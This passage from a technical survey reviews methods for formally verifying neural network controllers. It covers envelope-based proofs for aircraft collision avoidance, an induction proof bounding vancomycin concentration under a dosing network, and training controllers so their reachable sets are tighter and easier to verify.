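| 64, 64 | 2,147 | 3,026,098 | Not applicable |

The new method was more than 300 times as fast as dReal on the two networks that dReal could verify. The number of neurons is a poor guide to the number of regions, since the last network in the table needed about 330 times as many regions as the much larger network with 512 neurons.

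These tests provide little evidence about the effect of the McCormick parameter $\eta$, because Vertovec and colleagues fixed it at 1/2 throughout. They mention tuning it by gradient descent but did not try this.

None of the six systems has a neural network as its controller. Four have no control input. For the other two, the condition requires only that some allowed control keeps the state safe, so a separate mechanism must choose that control while the system runs. To verify a particular neural controller, the verifier would have to replace the best control with the network's output and relax that network as well.

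The conditions also do not cover the outer edge of the state region. In one benchmark, a drone flies at constant speed past an obstacle, and the region limits its position and keeps its heading within 90 degrees of straight ahead. Every trajectory must eventually leave this region, so no nonempty set inside it can be invariant. The certificate proves that the drone avoids the obstacle until it leaves the region. A proof for unlimited time would also need $B$ to be negative along the region's edge, or another argument that the state cannot cross it.

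### Reusing a safety proof

Control engineers have already found invariants for some systems, by hand or with other tools. VerSAILLE, the method that Teuber and colleagues developed, reuses them. It starts from a control envelope, which is a rule that states which actions are allowed in each state. A separate proof in differential dynamic logic, a logic for programs that interact with differential equations, establishes that any controller obeying the rule is safe for unlimited time. That proof supplies an invariant $\mathrm{Inv}(x)$. A tool then turns the rule into a formula $\mathrm{Allowed}(x, u)$. The remaining condition on the network is

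$$\mathrm{Inv}(x)\ \Rightarrow\ \mathrm{Allowed}\big(x, u(x)\big)\quad\text{for every } x.$$

If this condition holds, the safety proof also applies to the neural feedback loop. The condition does not include the plant's differential equations, so the verifier analyses only the network.

A simplified cruise-control example shows where the formulas come from. Let $p$ be the gap to the car ahead, $v \ge 0$ the speed at which it closes, and $b$ the strongest available braking. The gap must exceed the braking distance, so the invariant is $p > v^2/(2b)$. Suppose the network chooses an acceleration $a$ for the next $T$ seconds, and the car is still closing in at the end. The action is allowed if the invariant holds at that time:

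$$p - vT - \tfrac12 aT^2 > \frac{(v + aT)^2}{2b}.$$

Expanding the square produces $va$, the product of a state variable and the network's output. Most network verifiers accept only linear conditions, so Teuber and colleagues built a second tool, Mosaic. It encloses the polynomial terms in OVERT's piecewise linear bounds and passes the resulting linear problems to an existing verifier. It then checks each apparent violation against the exact polynomials. A ReLU network is linear in a small enough region around a violation, so this check involves only the network's inputs, not its neurons. For piecewise linear networks and polynomial conditions, Mosaic always reaches the correct answer given enough time.

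Teuber and colleagues applied both tools to eight networks for vertical collision avoidance, one for each previous advisory to the pilot. Each network has six hidden layers of 45 neurons. The analysis covered relative altitudes of up to 8,000 feet in either direction, whereas the competition's VerticalCAS benchmark starts from a range only 4 feet wide. For intruders in level flight, they proved two of the eight cases safe, in about 20 minutes each. The other six were unsafe, with 5,259 to 49,428 regions of violations each. When the intruder was climbing or descending, even the two networks proved safe for level flight had counterexamples. The proofs also don't cover moments when the network issues no alert.

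An envelope may forbid harmless actions, so a network that breaks its rule is not necessarily dangerous. But Teuber and colleagues found concrete failures in this case. In one, the network reverses an earlier instruction to climb, and the two aircraft come dangerously close six seconds later.

*Stability Verification of Neural Network Controllers using Mixed-Integer Programming* (Schwan, Jones and Kuhn, 2022) starts from a slower controller that is known to be stable and computes the largest difference between its output and the network's over the whole state region. If the slower controller can tolerate a disturbance of that size, the loop with the network is stable too.

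### A dosing guarantee from one linear condition

In some systems the invariant is obvious. *Vancomycert* (Sirman, Conway and colleagues, 2026) verifies a network that chooses doses of vancomycin, an antibiotic that can damage the kidneys at high concentrations. The safety property is that the concentration never exceeds a limit $C_{\text{safe}}$, however many doses the patient receives.

In their model, a dose $D$ contributes the following concentration after time $t$:

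$$C(D,t) = \frac{D\,k_a}{V(k_a-k_e)}\big(e^{-k_e t} - e^{-k_a t}\big),$$

where $k_a$ and $k_e$ are the rates at which the body absorbs and eliminates the drug, and $V$ is the volume it spreads through. The contribution peaks at $t^* = \ln(k_a/k_e)/(k_a-k_e)$. Its peak value is $mD$, where $m = e^{-k_e t^*}/V$ is a constant for each patient. The condition on the network is therefore

$$c + m\,u(c) \le C_{\text{safe}}\quad\text{for every concentration } c \text{ from } 0 \text{ to } C_{\text{safe}}.$$

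The guarantee, which has no time limit, follows by induction over doses. When the network gives a dose, the drug already present is past its peak and can only decline. The new dose adds at most $m\,u(c)$, so the total stays within the limit until the next dose, when the same argument applies. Sirman and colleagues checked the induction in the proof assistant Rocq and used the network verifier Marabou to check the condition on the network.

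The condition is linear in the network's output because $m$ is a fixed number. Sirman and colleagues note that if $V$ depended on the patient's age and weight, which are network inputs, the condition would become nonlinear. If only a range for $m$ were known, using its largest value would keep the condition linear, since doses are never negative.

The guarantee depends on several assumptions about the patient:

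- The body behaves like a single well-mixed volume, and the patient takes the drug by mouth.
- The values of $k_a$, $k_e$ and $V$ are exact and do not change during treatment.
- The time between doses is at least $t^*$.
- The network receives the true concentration.

A patient whose kidneys fail during treatment would violate the second assumption, because the body would then eliminate the drug more slowly.

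The formal theorem also includes only the drug that the controller has given, so it does not bound the actual concentration in a patient who already has some in the blood. The induction would still work if the network read the full concentration and all earlier doses were past their peak. Even then, the property only rules out overdoses, so a network that never gave any drug would satisfy it. Sirman and colleagues did not evaluate how well their network treats patients.

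### Training controllers to be easier to verify

The methods so far take the controller as given. Chaudhury and colleagues instead include the verifier in training. At each training iteration, they compute boxes for the whole horizon with recursive linear bound propagation and add the total volume of these boxes to the training loss:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{vol}} = \sum_{t=0}^{T}\ \prod_i \big(x_{U,i}(t) - x_{L,i}(t)\big).$$

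The bounds are differentiable with respect to the network's weights, so gradient descent can reduce their looseness. Another loss term penalises changes in the box's limits between late steps, which encourages the sets to settle. Chaudhury and colleagues used this term to train the unicycle controller whose box returned at step 23. They report that without it, the sets often kept growing or moved past the goal.

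To test the volume term, Chaudhury and colleagues trained two unicycle controllers with different weights on it in the loss. The sampled trajectories were almost identical, but the computed boxes were much tighter for the controller trained with the heavier weight. A controller can therefore become easier to verify with little change in its behavior. This agrees with the competition's navigation benchmark, where the controller trained on sets of states was far quicker to verify. The evidence is limited, since it comes from one pair of controllers and the paper gives no figures for the difference in tightness.

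The choice of controller mattered in another unicycle test, which started from a region 0.2 wide in each direction. With a linear controller, the sampled trajectories avoided both obstacles but the boxes did not. With a network of three hidden layers, the boxes also avoided the obstacles over all 24 steps.

The boxes avoided two obstacles over 20 steps on a quadrotor model with six state variables, each starting in an interval of width 1. The model contains products of velocities, but their coefficient is only 0.005. At the initial widths, the McCormick gap of one product therefore changes a velocity by at most 0.0005 per step. The experiment shows that training can help with wide initial sets, but it is a weak test of how well the method handles products.
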